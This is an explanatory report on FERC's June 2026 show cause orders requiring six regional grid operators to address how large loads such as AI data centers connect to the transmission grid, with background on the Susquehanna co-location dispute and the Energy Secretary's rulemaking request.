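# FERC's June 2026 orders on connecting AI data centers to the power grid

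## How large power users get connected, and what FERC did in June 2026

On 18 June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) voted unanimously to issue six parallel orders on how very large power users connect to the grid. FERC is the five-member US agency that regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales. Most new users of that size are data centers, many of them for artificial intelligence. Each order goes to one of the six regional grid operators under FERC's authority, and to the utilities that own the power lines there. PJM Interconnection covers the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) and the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) cover much of the middle of the country. The other three are the independent system operators of California (CAISO), New York (NYISO) and New England (ISO-NE). All of them must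 either defend their present rules for large users or say how they would fix them. FERC said it aims to get such users onto the grid faster while shielding other customers from the cost.

FERC's orders of 18 June 2026 did not change any rules. They rest on preliminary findings, and Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that they do not alter any grid operator's terms of service. They also do not require data centers to bring their own power plants or to cut their use when the grid is short of power. FERC wants the grid operators to consider offering those options as a way to quicker service. Early news coverage tended to report the orders' purpose as their result. For example, *Federal regulators order grid operators to speed power* (Daly and Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, said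 that regulators had ordered the operators to help large users connect more quickly. FERC wants that to happen, but the orders gave no data center a new right to faster service.

### Who owns, runs and regulates the grid

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over dozens or hundreds of miles, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it from substations to homes and businesses. Megawatts (MW) measure the rate of electricity use at a given moment. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Planners care most about the peak, the highest demand of the year, because the lines and power plants have to be big enough to meet it, even if they are partly idle the rest of the time. A house or shop connects to the distribution lines, but a user above about 20 MW needs a direct connection to the transmission system,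 according to *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from the nonprofit energy research group RMI. FERC's orders concern even larger users, with a suggested threshold of 50 MW.

In much of the country, one set of companies owns the transmission lines and a separate grid operator runs them. The transmission owners (PJM has more than forty) build and maintain the lines and substations. The grid operator, formally a regional transmission organization or independent system operator, directs the flow of power across all the owners' lines, plans for the region's long-term needs and runs the markets in which power plants sell their output. The local utility delivers power to final customers and bills them. One company often fills several of these roles. Commonwealth Edison in northern Illinois, for example, owns transmission lines and also serves retail customers, and a "vertically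 integrated" utility owns power plants as well.

FERC oversees wholesale sales, in which a power supplier sells to a utility, while state and local regulators oversee retail sales to the final user, according to FERC's public guide *RTO in America*. FERC also regulates interstate transmission. State commissions decide what retail customers pay and which companies may sell to them, and states have authority over where a data center or transmission line goes. A 500 MW data center is a retail customer that affects the interstate grid, so it falls under both federal and state regulation.

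FERC regulates grid operators through their tariffs, the documents on file with FERC that set the rates, terms and conditions of each operator's service. Grid operators work out changes with utilities and other interested parties and submit them to FERC, and the agency's *What are Wholesale Electricity Markets?* describes it as having the final say. By law, the terms must be just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. Utilities also have retail tariffs, which state commissions approve. Much of FERC's complaint in June concerns gaps in the tariffs on file with FERC. For instance, PJM's tariff contains no study provisions specific to large users.

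The six regions cover about 200 million people in more than 30 states and the District of Columbia. According to FERC staff quoted in Power Magazine's *FERC Orders All Six Regional Grid Operators*, they account for nearly two-thirds of the load served under FERC-regulated rates, a measure that excludes some US demand. The Southeast and most of the West outside California have no regional grid operator, and the orders do not apply to utilities there. Most of Texas is outside FERC's jurisdiction because its grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), runs a system almost wholly separate from those of other states, so its power sales do not count as interstate commerce. Linklaters (2026), a law firm, notes that Texas regulators approved their own new process for large users on the same day as the FERC orders.

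### From request to power: a 500 MW example

Suppose a developer wants to build a 500 MW data center in PJM's region. It would use about half the output of a large reactor. Most utilities designed their connection procedures for users below 50 to 100 MW, according to Thomas and Matevosyan's *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a technical association of the power industry. They drew seven phases from the most complete procedures now in use and found that only a minority of places have all seven.

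The developer first talks to the local utility about the site, the amount of power and the date. The developer then submits a formal application with a deposit, electrical diagrams, a computer model of the facility and a schedule of how its demand will grow, since many data centers open well below their final demand. Next, the utility, or the transmission owner if that is a different company, does a quick feasibility study based more on engineering judgment than on simulation. The study gives the developer a rough cost and date.

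The next step is the system impact study, which RMI calls the most critical. Engineers update a model of the existing grid with the lines they expect to enter service soon and the new 500 MW load at its proposed connection point. They simulate the hours most likely to cause trouble, such as the summer and winter peaks and the spring hours when demand is light. If a line overloads or the voltage goes outside reliability standards, they design a remedy.

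Some of the resulting equipment serves only the data center, such as breakers, transformers and perhaps a short line to the nearest substation. The developer normally pays for all of this. The rest is network upgrades, which are additions to the shared transmission system, such as heavier wire on an existing line, a bigger transformer or a new line. On a crowded grid, these upgrades can be far from the data center. A wider group of customers often pays for them. A facilities study then turns the list of required work into construction designs with firmer prices and dates.

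PJM has a small part in connecting large power users. In a statement for PJM to a FERC conference, Bresler (2024) said that the local transmission owner or distribution company has traditionally added load annually. FERC's June order to PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), describes the process. The transmission owner presents the upgrades it has chosen to committees where other interested parties can comment. PJM then applies a "do no harm" test, which checks whether the new facilities would hurt the reliability of the wider system. PJM does not consider at that point whether a cheaper or quicker upgrade would have served the data center equally well. When several large users together strain the regional network, PJM may plan a regional project instead.

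Once the studies are done, the developer signs an agreement and often posts financial security. The developer builds the data center, and the utility builds the upgrades. After testing, the utility energizes the site. RMI estimates that the whole process takes from several months to several years.

Utilities spend some of that time on requests for facilities that will never be built. Developers often cannot tell in advance which utility will offer power soonest or at what price, so they sometimes file several applications for one facility, and utility staff have to process them all. Where a utility studies requests one after another, each slow case delays those behind it, and a speculative project can skew the results for neighboring projects, because engineers may have sized those projects' upgrades assuming it would go ahead. Thomas and Matevosyan also found utilities and grid operators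 duplicating each other's work or starting from conflicting assumptions. A project that clears every study may still wait years for the upgrades to be built before it can draw its full 500 MW.

The process for connecting power plants is more settled. FERC standardized it for large generators in 2003, and a new plant in PJM today enters a single regional queue with defined study phases and decision points. A data center developer instead follows the procedures of whichever transmission owner has the nearest lines, and some owners have no written rules for large users. FERC recognized that PJM and the transmission owners may already study large users, but its preliminary view is that the tariff does not describe these studies clearly enough to prevent disputes, manage reliability risks or discourage speculative requests. FERC also thinks that without a clear process, the studies may miss some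 of the effects on the transmission system.

### Why the data center is usually not the transmission customer

In this example the data center uses the power, but it probably has no transmission contract with PJM. It buys "bundled" retail service, in which the local utility supplies both the electricity and its delivery. The utility takes transmission service for all its customers and pays a charge based on how much they draw when demand on the system peaks.

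PJM's tariff calls a party entitled to take that service an "eligible customer". Utilities, power marketers and companies that generate power for resale qualify. A retail user such as a data center qualifies only where state law requires a utility to offer transmission separately from electricity, or where the transmission owner does so voluntarily. The June orders therefore refer throughout to "transmission service to Eligible Customers on behalf of large loads". A load is anything that draws power from the grid.

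This wording affects how the orders reach data centers. If a grid operator adopts a new service or payment agreement in response, the terms will in most cases bind the utility first and reach the data center through a retail contract under state regulation. The wording also means that a very large user can connect without anyone filing a new request for transmission service. A utility that already has network service, the kind that covers all its customers, can notify PJM that it is adding load. FERC wrote its order to PJM to cover such cases, including new and modified delivery points and large users that appear only as part of the growth a utility reports.

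### Demand forecasts and building times

PJM faces some of the steepest growth in demand. Its board told members in August 2025 that peak demand would rise by 32 GW from 2024 to 2030, with data centers accounting for 30 GW. In January 2026 PJM lowered its forecast of the 2030 peak by 875 MW, less than 3 percent of the expected growth, citing better forecasting methods. It still projected significant increases over the next 20 years.

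Forecasts for individual utilities show more dramatic growth and are less stable. FERC cites AES Ohio, which expects more than 6.3 GW of new load by 2032, enough to nearly triple its current peak. Commonwealth Edison told PJM to expect 11 GW of additional demand by 2040, 6 GW more than it had forecast a year earlier. A forecast that more than doubles in a year is a poor basis for deciding on a transmission line that will last for decades, and other customers have reason to worry about paying for the line if the data centers do not come.

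The US Department of Energy estimated in 2025 that US electricity demand would grow by 15 to 20 percent over a decade, and Thomas and Matevosyan still use that estimate in their June 2026 report. Data centers now account for about 5 percent of US demand. Daly and Levy cite research by the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, suggesting that this share could triple by 2035.

Load queues give much larger but less reliable numbers. In March 2026 ERCOT had requests for more than 410 GW of new load, and nearly 88 percent of the projects were data centers. A month earlier the data firm Cleanview had counted some 650 planned data center projects in the United States, with a combined peak of 176 GW. The two counts surely differ in method, but a queue in one state that is more than twice the national total must include many duplicates and projects unlikely to be built. MISO, which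 covers all or part of 15 states, reported only about 13 GW in its load queue, so the figures are also hard to compare between regions.

Even the sound projects have a timing problem, because data centers are faster to build than the transmission lines and new power plants that would serve them. A new data center takes about two to three years to develop. Transmission takes much longer because its builders must plan a route, obtain permits and order equipment before construction starts. A data center occupies one site that the developer has bought or leased, while a transmission line may cross the land of many owners and the territory of several permitting authorities, and an objection at any point can hold up the rest. Daly and Levy report that shortages of transformers, gas turbines and skilled labor hold up construction of all three.

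Faster studies would therefore remove only part of the wait. Even if a utility finishes its study in three months instead of twelve, it may find that the site needs a new line, and the data center could be finished years before that line is. States still control the permits for the line. FERC can press for terms that let a data center draw some power in the meantime or that reduce the upgrades it needs, and a good part of the June orders covers such terms.

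## From the Energy Secretary's request to the June orders

To avoid waiting years for a new transmission line, a developer can build a data center beside an existing power plant and take electricity straight from it. This is called co-location, and the data center connects on the generator's side of the point where the plant meets the grid. It is hard to say whether such a data center still uses the grid, and therefore whether it should help pay for the grid. In October 2025, when Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for rules on large power users of every kind, FERC had already been dealing with that question in PJM for more than a year. The June 2026 orders grew out of both Wright's request and the work on PJM.

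### The dispute over the Susquehanna nuclear plant

Talen Energy's Susquehanna plant in northeastern Pennsylvania has two reactors with a combined output of 2,520 MW. In March 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement* (2024), Talen announced the sale of a 960 MW data center campus at the plant to Amazon Web Services and a long-term agreement to supply its power. The plant's connection agreement with PJM and the local utility, PPL, already allowed 300 MW of data center load, 150 MW behind each reactor. FERC had accepted that arrangement in 2023 without opposition. In June 2024 PJM asked FERC for permission to raise the limit to 480 MW. PJM had calculated that the plant could divert that much power without materially affecting the transmission system, but that anything more would require upgrades.

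The new agreement treated the data center as a user that takes nothing from the grid. If a reactor shut down, protective equipment would disconnect the data center so it could not draw power through PPL's lines. The data center would therefore not count as "network load", the demand that PJM plans for and that is charged for transmission service.

Exelon and American Electric Power (AEP), which own utilities in several PJM states, protested. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) records their reasons. They argued that a nuclear plant cannot run without electricity from the grid, so a data center that depends on the plant depends on the grid too. A data center's demand also varies, and reactors typically do not adjust their output to match, so other power plants would have to make up the difference. They pointed out that one of the reactors had gone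 down unexpectedly in November 2023, and apparently no load was cut off. Their consultants estimated that the arrangement could shift as much as $140 million a year onto other customers.

Constellation and Vistra, two large owners of power plants, replied that the data center would receive no service from the grid. PPL was building no new transmission for it, so they saw no reason for other customers' costs to change. PJM's independent market monitor called the data center's isolation from the grid an "illusion".

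The $140 million estimate could be much higher than any cost the data center would impose on others. The consultants priced 480 MW of almost constant use at one of PPL's retail rates, including distribution charges and taxes, which gives roughly the bill the data center would avoid. PPL also thought the estimate was too high. Still, the objection about backup and balancing does not depend on that number.

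FERC rejected the new agreement on 1 November 2024 by two votes to one. Two of the five commissioners took no part (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Rejects Co-Located Load Increase Proposal at Nuclear Facility*, 2024). PJM has a standard connection agreement for power plants. To use different terms for one plant, it must show that they are necessary, which is harder than showing that they are just as good. In a narrow ruling, FERC found that PJM had not done so. Willie Phillips, then FERC's chairman, dissented. In a statement that FERC published, he called the decision "a step backward for both electric reliability and national security".

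FERC upheld the ruling in April 2025, and the plant's owner challenged the decision in a federal appeals court. The earlier 300 MW agreement stayed in place, but developers elsewhere in PJM still did not know what a data center beside a power plant would have to pay for the grid.

### How FERC came to rewrite PJM's co-location rules

PJM's members had tried for almost two years to agree on co-location rules and failed, and PJM had only non-binding guidance. On 22 November 2024, Constellation filed a complaint arguing that PJM's tariff was unlawful because it had no rules for power plants serving data centers that are fully isolated from the grid.

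FERC had also held a conference on co-location on the day of the Susquehanna ruling. Afterwards, the organization of state regulators in PJM's region told FERC that a plant's sale of power to a data center next door is a retail sale, which only the states may regulate. PPL accepted that FERC does not regulate retail relationships but still wanted FERC to stop these arrangements from shifting costs onto other grid users.

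On 20 February 2025 FERC combined the complaint with the record of the conference and issued a show cause order to PJM and its transmission owners, the same kind of order that all six grid operators would receive 16 months later. FERC said PJM's tariff appeared unjust and unreasonable because it lacked clear terms for co-location, and gave PJM and the owners 30 days to defend the tariff or explain how they would fix it. The vote was unanimous, and FERC began with PJM because so many co-location cases were coming from there, according to the American Public Power Association.

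FERC also rejected a proposal from Exelon's utilities that day. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Institutes Show Cause Proceeding on Co-Location Issues in PJM* (2025), the utilities wanted any co-located user synchronized with the grid to take one of the existing kinds of transmission service. Less than four months earlier, FERC had rejected the contract that suited Talen.

PJM answered in March 2025 that its tariff was lawful but could be improved. It described eight ways to serve a co-located data center, three of which its tariff already allowed, and supported five of the eight. FERC's *Order on Show Cause Proceeding*, issued on 18 December 2025, found PJM's tariff unjust and unreasonable and granted part of Constellation's complaint. It required PJM to write rules for power plants that serve co-located users. Whoever buys transmission for such a user would have to choose between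 ordinary network service and new services for users that limit what they draw from the grid.

FERC also told PJM to revise an older rule on customers with their own generators. The rule let a utility subtract those generators' output from its peak demand before PJM calculated the utility's transmission charges. FERC concluded that this shifted costs to other transmission customers.

PJM filed its revisions in January and February 2026, and in April FERC asked for further changes. Power Magazine's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026) predicted that the full rules would probably not be active until 2027, about two years after the show cause order. Those rules would cover only one region and one way of connecting. The December decision did not help most data centers, which connect to the grid in the ordinary way.

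### What Chris Wright asked for in October 2025

Wright had already raised that wider problem while the PJM case was still pending. Section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act allows the Energy Secretary to propose rules to FERC and set a reasonable deadline for final action. FERC must consider the proposal and act on it, but can reject it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's memo *Administration Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025) describes this authority as seldom used. Wright used it on 23 October 2025 and gave FERC until 30 April 2026 to act.

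The proposal was an advance notice of proposed rulemaking. FERC describes this as an early step, in which it gathers comments before deciding whether to propose specific changes. Wright hoped for a final rule by the deadline. To meet it, FERC would have had to collect comments on the notice, draft a rule, take comments on the draft and issue the final version in about six months.

In the letter accompanying the notice, published as the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy's Direction that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission Initiate Rulemaking* (2025), Wright acknowledged that FERC had not historically regulated how power users connect. But he argued that it could, because connecting to the transmission system is part of using it. He modeled his proposal on FERC's standard process for connecting generators, which applies above 20 MW, and suggested the same threshold for new power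 users. He also asked for views on other thresholds and on whether there should be one at all.

Several of the notice's 14 principles would extend parts of the generator process to data centers. Developers would pay standard study deposits, show that their projects were ready and face penalties for withdrawing, which should discourage the duplicate and speculative requests that take up utilities' time. Where practicable, grid planners would study new power users and new power plants together. A 500 MW data center and a new power plant might each need a new line if planners studied them separately. If the two are close together, the plant can supply the data center, and both may need less new transmission.

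Wright also proposed terms for "hybrid facilities", where a power user and a generator share a connection to the grid. Planners would study the amount of power the site asks to inject into the grid or withdraw from it, rather than the full capacity of the user and generator. In Wright's example, the developer of a site with a 500 MW user and a 600 MW generator could ask to inject 100 MW and withdraw nothing. The site would need protective equipment to keep it within those limits.

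This resembles the Susquehanna arrangement, and Wright's payment terms fell between the two sides in that dispute. The charge for transmission service would depend on the site's withdrawal rights, so there would be no charge for a data center without them, as Talen wanted. But the utility serving the data center would pay for ancillary services based on the data center's peak demand, with no discount for the on-site generator. These services include the reserves and balancing that keep the grid stable, and Exelon and AEP had complained that the Susquehanna data center would use them for free.

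Under Wright's proposal, users that let the grid operator curtail their consumption would get a faster study, as would hybrid facilities that also let the operator control their generators. Accepting curtailment would be optional. Wright asked whether planners could finish the faster study in 60 days. It could help most where a curtailable user needs few upgrades.

Wright proposed that large users pay for 100 percent of the network upgrades that the studies assign to them. The notice leaves open whether they should get some of that money back through credits over a number of years, which greatly affects who finally pays. Users could also build certain upgrades themselves, on the same terms as generator developers.

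Another principle covered existing power plants whose owners want to redirect part of their output from the grid to a data center. Planners would first have to study the effect on the grid at least three years ahead, including expected growth in demand. The plant could switch only once any upgrades needed for reliability were in service, and its owner would pay for them.

### What the commenters wanted

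FERC invited comments on 27 October. Initial comments came in on 21 November and replies on 5 December. NARUC, the association of state utility regulators, counted roughly 175 initial comments in its *Reply Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners*, and FERC later put the whole record at more than 3,500 pages. Commenters disagreed mostly about who should write the rules, and hardly any opposed the goal of quicker connections.

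State regulators were the firmest opponents. All 19 state commissions that filed comments worried that federal control over these connections would or could intrude on their authority over retail service. NARUC's *Initial Comments of the National Association of Regulatory Utility Commissioners* (2025) cited at least 20 states that had adopted or were considering their own terms for large users, such as minimum contract lengths and financial commitments. Georgia's commission expected nearly 10 GW of new large loads and told FERC it needed no federal help. It had recently required customers above 100 MW to cover their cost of service, according to New Project Media's *State regulators fire initial salvos against FERC rulemaking over large-load interconnection*. NARUC asked FERC to hold a two-day conference in January 2026 before going further, but it agreed with Wright that if FERC wrote a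 rule, large users should pay all of their upgrade costs.

Several technology companies were wary of the proposal, although the industry had the most to gain from faster connections. Meta opposed a uniform national rule. It wanted FERC to start with guidance, best practices and some minimum standards, because detailed rules could slow down utilities that already connect data centers efficiently. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, urged a "measured approach" that respected the states' role. Equinix, which runs data centers, took no position on who should regulate but wanted federal and state authorities to coordinate.

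Sources disagree about whether technology companies support a stronger federal role. *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts them among the supporters. Latitude Media's *What's in FERC's large load interconnection docket* found that they largely sided with the states on jurisdiction and were divided over whether to pay the full cost of upgrades. The passages NARUC selected from Meta's and the Data Center Coalition's comments fit Latitude Media's account better, but NARUC chose them to support its own case. Microsoft and several data center developers asked for clear and consistent tariff terms, which FERC could provide without taking over the connection process.

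Many utilities also wanted FERC to avoid a fight over jurisdiction. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said FERC could make meaningful reforms without one. The Large Public Power Council doubted that FERC had the authority and feared it would end up controlling the transmission part of retail rates. Duke Energy, like Georgia's commission, wanted any rule to apply only in regions with a grid operator. Smaller utilities that buy transmission service from others were more concerned about cost. Buckeye Power, which supplies electric cooperatives in Ohio, said about 10 GW of growth around Dominion's territory, driven largely by data centers, had led to roughly $12 billion of transmission investment across PJM.

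Power plant owners mostly wanted clearer rules, but they disagreed about how Wright proposed to get them. Talen, still without its larger Susquehanna agreement, warned that the proposal would cause litigation between FERC and the states and delay new power plants. Constellation complained of significant delays in connecting large users in PJM and supported clear tariff terms. Vistra said that PJM's tariff did not show how PJM and the transmission owners decide which upgrades a large user needs, and that existing customers might be paying too much of the cost. FERC took up Vistra's complaint in its June order to PJM.

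Consumer advocates also wanted protection from those costs, and some were open to federal rules. The Joint Consumer Advocates of Pennsylvania and Delaware supported the 20 MW threshold. They also accepted shorter studies, as long as the studies fully counted the costs to others and FERC did not improperly override state authority. Ohio's consumer advocate asked for more information about large loads joining the grid. The National Association of State Utility Consumer Advocates (NASUCA) was more skeptical and saw nothing in the notice to support Wright's claim that state authority over retail sales would stay intact. In its reply, NASUCA (2025) cited statements from Microsoft and Amazon that power should stay affordable for all customers.

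### The choice FERC made in June 2026

In January 2026 the White House and the governors of PJM states agreed on a statement of principles for the region. On 16 April, two weeks before Wright's deadline, FERC announced that it would act by the end of June. In the three-page *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), the commissioners agreed with Wright that reform was urgent and promised a response that would be "quick, efficient, and legally durable", but did not say whether it would be a rule. They cited their December decision on PJM and their January approval of new procedures for large users in SPP as signs of progress.

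FERC therefore missed the deadline, but the Energy Department did not publicly complain. Deputy Secretary James Danly praised the announcement as proof of the chairman's commitment to Wright's request, according to T&D World's *FERC Targets June 2026 Action on Large Load Interconnection Proceeding*.

On 18 June FERC chose six show cause orders over a national rule. Chairman Laura Swett wrote in a concurrence that it did so largely for speed, according to Linklaters' *FERC orders data center integration reforms* (2026). The orders are narrower than Wright's proposal because they cover only the six grid operators' regions. Their suggested threshold of 50 MW, for lines above 69 kilovolts, is also higher than Wright's 20 MW and matches one FERC had already approved for SPP.

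FERC also issued a separate order that day in the older PJM co-location case. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026) describes both orders. In the co-location case, FERC had already ruled against PJM's tariff in December. It now accepted some of PJM's revisions, rejected others and settled certain rates and terms for the new transmission services. For large users that connect to the grid in the ordinary way, FERC had only made a preliminary finding and demanded that PJM respond, the same stage the co-location case had reached in February 2025.

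## What the six orders require, and by when

In all six June orders, FERC opened cases on its own initiative under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets it investigate rates and terms already in force and replace any it finds unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. An outside party can also start such a case by filing a complaint, as Constellation did over co-location in PJM.

### How FERC can replace a tariff

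Each case begins with a preliminary finding. FERC told PJM that its tariff appears to be unlawful because it lacks certain terms for large users. PJM and its transmission owners could either argue that the tariff is lawful without those terms or describe changes that would fix the problem if FERC ruled against the tariff. They can describe changes without conceding that the tariff is unlawful, as PJM did in the co-location case, where it maintained that its tariff was lawful and still suggested improvements.

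FERC's news release described a stricter choice, between justifying the tariff and filing changes to it. But under the order to PJM, explaining the changes is enough, so an operator could meet the deadline without formally proposing any.

Data center developers, state regulators, consumer advocates and anyone else with an interest can then file answers. FERC must decide on that record whether the tariff is unlawful. It can impose replacement terms only after a final finding against the tariff, and those terms must also be just and reasonable. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026), a law firm's client alert, describes the orders as shifting the burden to the grid operators. The operators must answer first, but the Act still puts the burden of proof on whoever challenges the existing terms, which here means FERC.

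FERC "strongly" encouraged the operators to make this unnecessary by filing their own changes under section 205 of the Act. In a section 205 filing, a utility or grid operator proposes new terms and FERC accepts them if they are just and reasonable. FERC does not have to find the old terms unlawful first, and the proposal does not have to be the best one available.

Suppose PJM proposed to define a large user as one with a peak demand of at least 75 MW. Under section 205, FERC would have to accept that figure if it was reasonable, even if FERC preferred 50 MW. To choose 50 MW itself under section 206, FERC would first have to find PJM's tariff unlawful because it lacked a definition. Commissioner David LaCerte described the operators' advantage as being the "first wielder of the pen", and ISO New England repeated the phrase in slides for its stakeholders.

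PJM and its transmission owners hold filing rights over different parts of the tariff, so a full set of reforms may need filings from both. Each filing should identify which of FERC's concerns it addresses and how. Wright's notice and FERC's April order had invited such proposals, but FERC noted that PJM had filed none by 18 June.

### Why FERC did not write a national rule

Many in the industry expected FERC to answer Wright with a national rule. In a separate statement attached to the PJM order, Chairman Laura Swett said FERC issued six orders instead because they would be quicker and would suit regions that differ widely.

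Even after FERC issues a final rule, parties usually request rehearing, and each utility and grid operator then files tariff changes to comply, often several times. Swett cited Order No. 2023, FERC's latest overhaul of how power plants connect. FERC gave its first notice of that rule in July 2021, and compliance was still unfinished in June 2026. FERC proposed Order No. 2222, which opens wholesale markets to groups of small energy resources, in November 2016, and some grid operators had still not fully implemented it nearly ten years later. Swett did not predict that a rule on large users would take as long.

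A show cause order can also be slow. In June 2026, FERC was still ordering corrections in the co-location case it had opened in PJM 16 months earlier. That case has moved much faster than Order No. 2222, but it is still slow for a developer who can build a data center in two or three years. The six new cases could move faster if the operators file proposals that FERC can accept.

The argument from regional differences is stronger. CAISO does not offer the standard transmission services that FERC's national rules rely on, and it has no formal process for requesting transmission service. Its transmission owners handle new power users under their own procedures. New England has seen relatively few data center proposals, while data center capacity in MISO has grown by 43 percent a year since 2020, according to Wilson and Li. A national rule would have needed exceptions for such cases, and FERC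 would have had to settle them during compliance.

The six orders are also harder to challenge in court, at least for now, because they rely on FERC's established authority over transmission service, apply only to operators it already regulates, and avoid the wider authority that Wright had asked it to claim. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) cites energy analysts who say this shields FERC for the moment from litigation over its authority. A final ruling that replaces a tariff could still be challenged in court.

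FERC's choice to use six separate cases instead of a general rulemaking also has drawbacks. The cases could produce six definitions of a large user and six study processes, and a company building in several regions would have to learn each region's version. Commissioner Judy Chang noted that Section 206 cases restrict private contact between commissioners and interested parties, including state regulators, more than a general rulemaking would. She therefore urged everyone affected to put detailed evidence on the record in each region.

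The orders do not apply to utilities outside the six regions, but *Accelerating Grid Access for Large Loads*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe, notes that Swett encouraged those utilities to file proposals voluntarily. FERC could still write a national rule, and it has kept the docket for Wright's proposal open, according to Foley & Lardner.

### What each operator has to address

FERC sorted the reforms into five areas. In the table, "yes" means that FERC raised the issue in its order and wants a response, not that the operator must adopt a particular reform.

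| Area of reform | MISO, CAISO, NYISO and ISO-NE | PJM | SPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications, studies and operating requirements for large users | Yes | Yes | Two gaps: considering alternatives to conventional upgrades, and standard contract terms for operating requirements |
| Publishing upgrade costs and protecting other customers from them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terms for co-located users and customers with their own generators | Yes | No (separate case) | Yes |
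| Transmission services for users that can limit their demand | Yes | Yes, for users that are not co-located | Yes |
| Connecting generators that serve nearby or co-located users | Yes | Yes | Largely in place; FERC asks how the existing process could cover co-location |

FERC is settling PJM's co-location terms in the older case. The new order still covers connecting new power plants that would serve co-located users, because PJM's ordinary process for connecting generators could delay those plants.

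SPP has fewer gaps to fill because FERC approved its study process for large users in January 2026, along with a faster process for generators built to serve them. FERC presents SPP as a model in the other orders, but told PJM that it did not expect an identical process and that a tariff can be lawful without SPP's exact provisions.

### The deadlines

The deadlines ran from 18 June. Anyone who wanted to become a party to a case had 21 days to ask. Each grid operator had 30 days to report on how it would ensure enough generation for existing and new large users, with a schedule for any proposals it was considering. The 30th day fell on a weekend, so the reports were due on Monday 20 July.

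The operators and transmission owners had 60 days, until 17 August, to defend their tariffs or describe changes. Other parties then had 30 days to answer, until about 16 September, according to NASUCA's *FERC ANOPR Interconnecting Large Load* (2026).

An operator that wanted to prepare a section 205 filing could ask FERC to put its case on hold (in abeyance). The request was due within 45 days, by 3 August, so that FERC could decide before the main deadline. FERC warned that it would not grant such requests "reflexively". It expected a solid description of the planned filing and a specific explanation of when the operator would submit it. An operator could also ask to pause only part of its case and respond to the rest on time.

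FERC capped any pause at 90 days from the August deadline and said it would look "with great disfavor" on requests for more time. CAISO's *Motion for Abeyance* (2026) put the end of that period at 16 November. The schedule was tight for some operators. Before the orders, NYISO had planned to file changes for large users by December 2026 and for co-located users only in 2027, according to Wilson and Li.

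In the ordering paragraphs of the PJM case, FERC set no deadline for its final decision. It did set a "refund effective date", the earliest date from which it can order refunds if it later finds that customers paid unlawful rates. The Act let FERC choose any date from the publication of its notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to five months afterwards. FERC chose the publication date, as it usually does, to give customers the most protection. Refunds under section 206 can cover at most the 15 months after that date, even if the case takes longer. Refunds may matter less here than in an ordinary rate dispute, because much of FERC's complaint concerns missing procedures rather than overcharges.

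### Agreements already signed or nearly finished

Many data center developers already have contracts with utilities or are negotiating them. FERC intends its reforms to apply only to the future. It told PJM and the transmission owners that any tariff changes should come with an implementation period that minimizes disruption to existing commercial arrangements, and should allow a reasonable time to finish agreements that are nearly complete when the changes reach FERC.

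If a developer signed an agreement for a 500 MW data center in July 2026 and PJM filed new terms in November, FERC would expect PJM to protect that agreement. A developer still settling the last details in November should get time to finish. One who had only begun talks would probably come under the new terms. Since the test for unfinished agreements depends on the filing date, not 18 June, developers had some reason to hurry.

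FERC has not defined "reasonable" or "nearing completion", and has asked for further arguments on how the protection should work. Swett said the protection would give investors certainty, but a generous version could exempt much of the current wave of data centers from the new rules, including those meant to protect other customers from the data centers' costs.

### The 20 MW mistake and the limits of the orders

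Some early reports gave the wrong size threshold. Energy Central's *FERC Large Load Interconnection Action* (2026), posted the day after the orders, described them as covering users of 20 MW or more. FERC suggested 50 MW; the 20 MW figure was Wright's. FERC's suggested definition covers only new commercial or industrial users that are not co-located with a generator. It counts all the demand at a single site, even if the site has several grid connections, so a developer could not avoid it by splitting one campus between two substations.

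Even the 50 MW threshold is not binding. FERC wrote that such a definition appears reasonable, but each operator can propose its own or defend having none. Regulators in Nebraska and New Mexico had recommended 50 MW in comments to FERC, while the utility DTE and the transmission company ITC preferred a threshold between 50 and 100 MW.

The orders place no immediate obligations on individual data centers, as Foley & Lardner point out, and bringing generation or cutting demand would be optional. FERC also left states in charge of retail rates and of choosing, siting and permitting power plants. In PJM, it did not try to change how the grid operator and the transmission owners divide up studies. It did not require several municipal and cooperative transmission owners, such as Cleveland's public power utility, to respond, because the Act does not treat them as public utilities. PJM must answer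 for their terms in its tariff.

### What the five commissioners added

All five commissioners supported the PJM order, and each attached a separate statement. Swett defended the choice of six orders and argued that most of the regional markets are too slow and rigid to adapt to new technology.

David Rosner grouped the reforms under consumer protection, reliability, transparency and innovation. FERC has asked the operators whether their tariffs are lawful without cost recovery agreements, under which a customer that needs a grid upgrade would owe a minimum payment even if its data center never opened. Rosner wrote that the orders "require" these agreements, which overstates their present effect, but he also welcomed other ways to protect consumers. He urged operators to check whether developers control a physical site before counting their projects in demand forecasts. He also pressed the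 North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which develops reliability standards for the grid, to finish the first phase of its work on large computing loads in 2026.

Lindsay See asked state regulators whether the cost information FERC proposes to publish would be detailed enough to let them divide transmission costs fairly among retail customers. She supported FERC's policy of spreading most upgrade costs across transmission customers, but only if utilities seriously consider technologies that could make the upgrades cheaper.

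Chang was the most cautious. The new services for flexible users would mean running the grid "tighter" than in the past, and Chang wanted evidence on whether that creates reliability risks. Chang also doubted that contracts between a transmission owner and a utility would protect other customers if the payments were unrelated to the cost of serving the data center.

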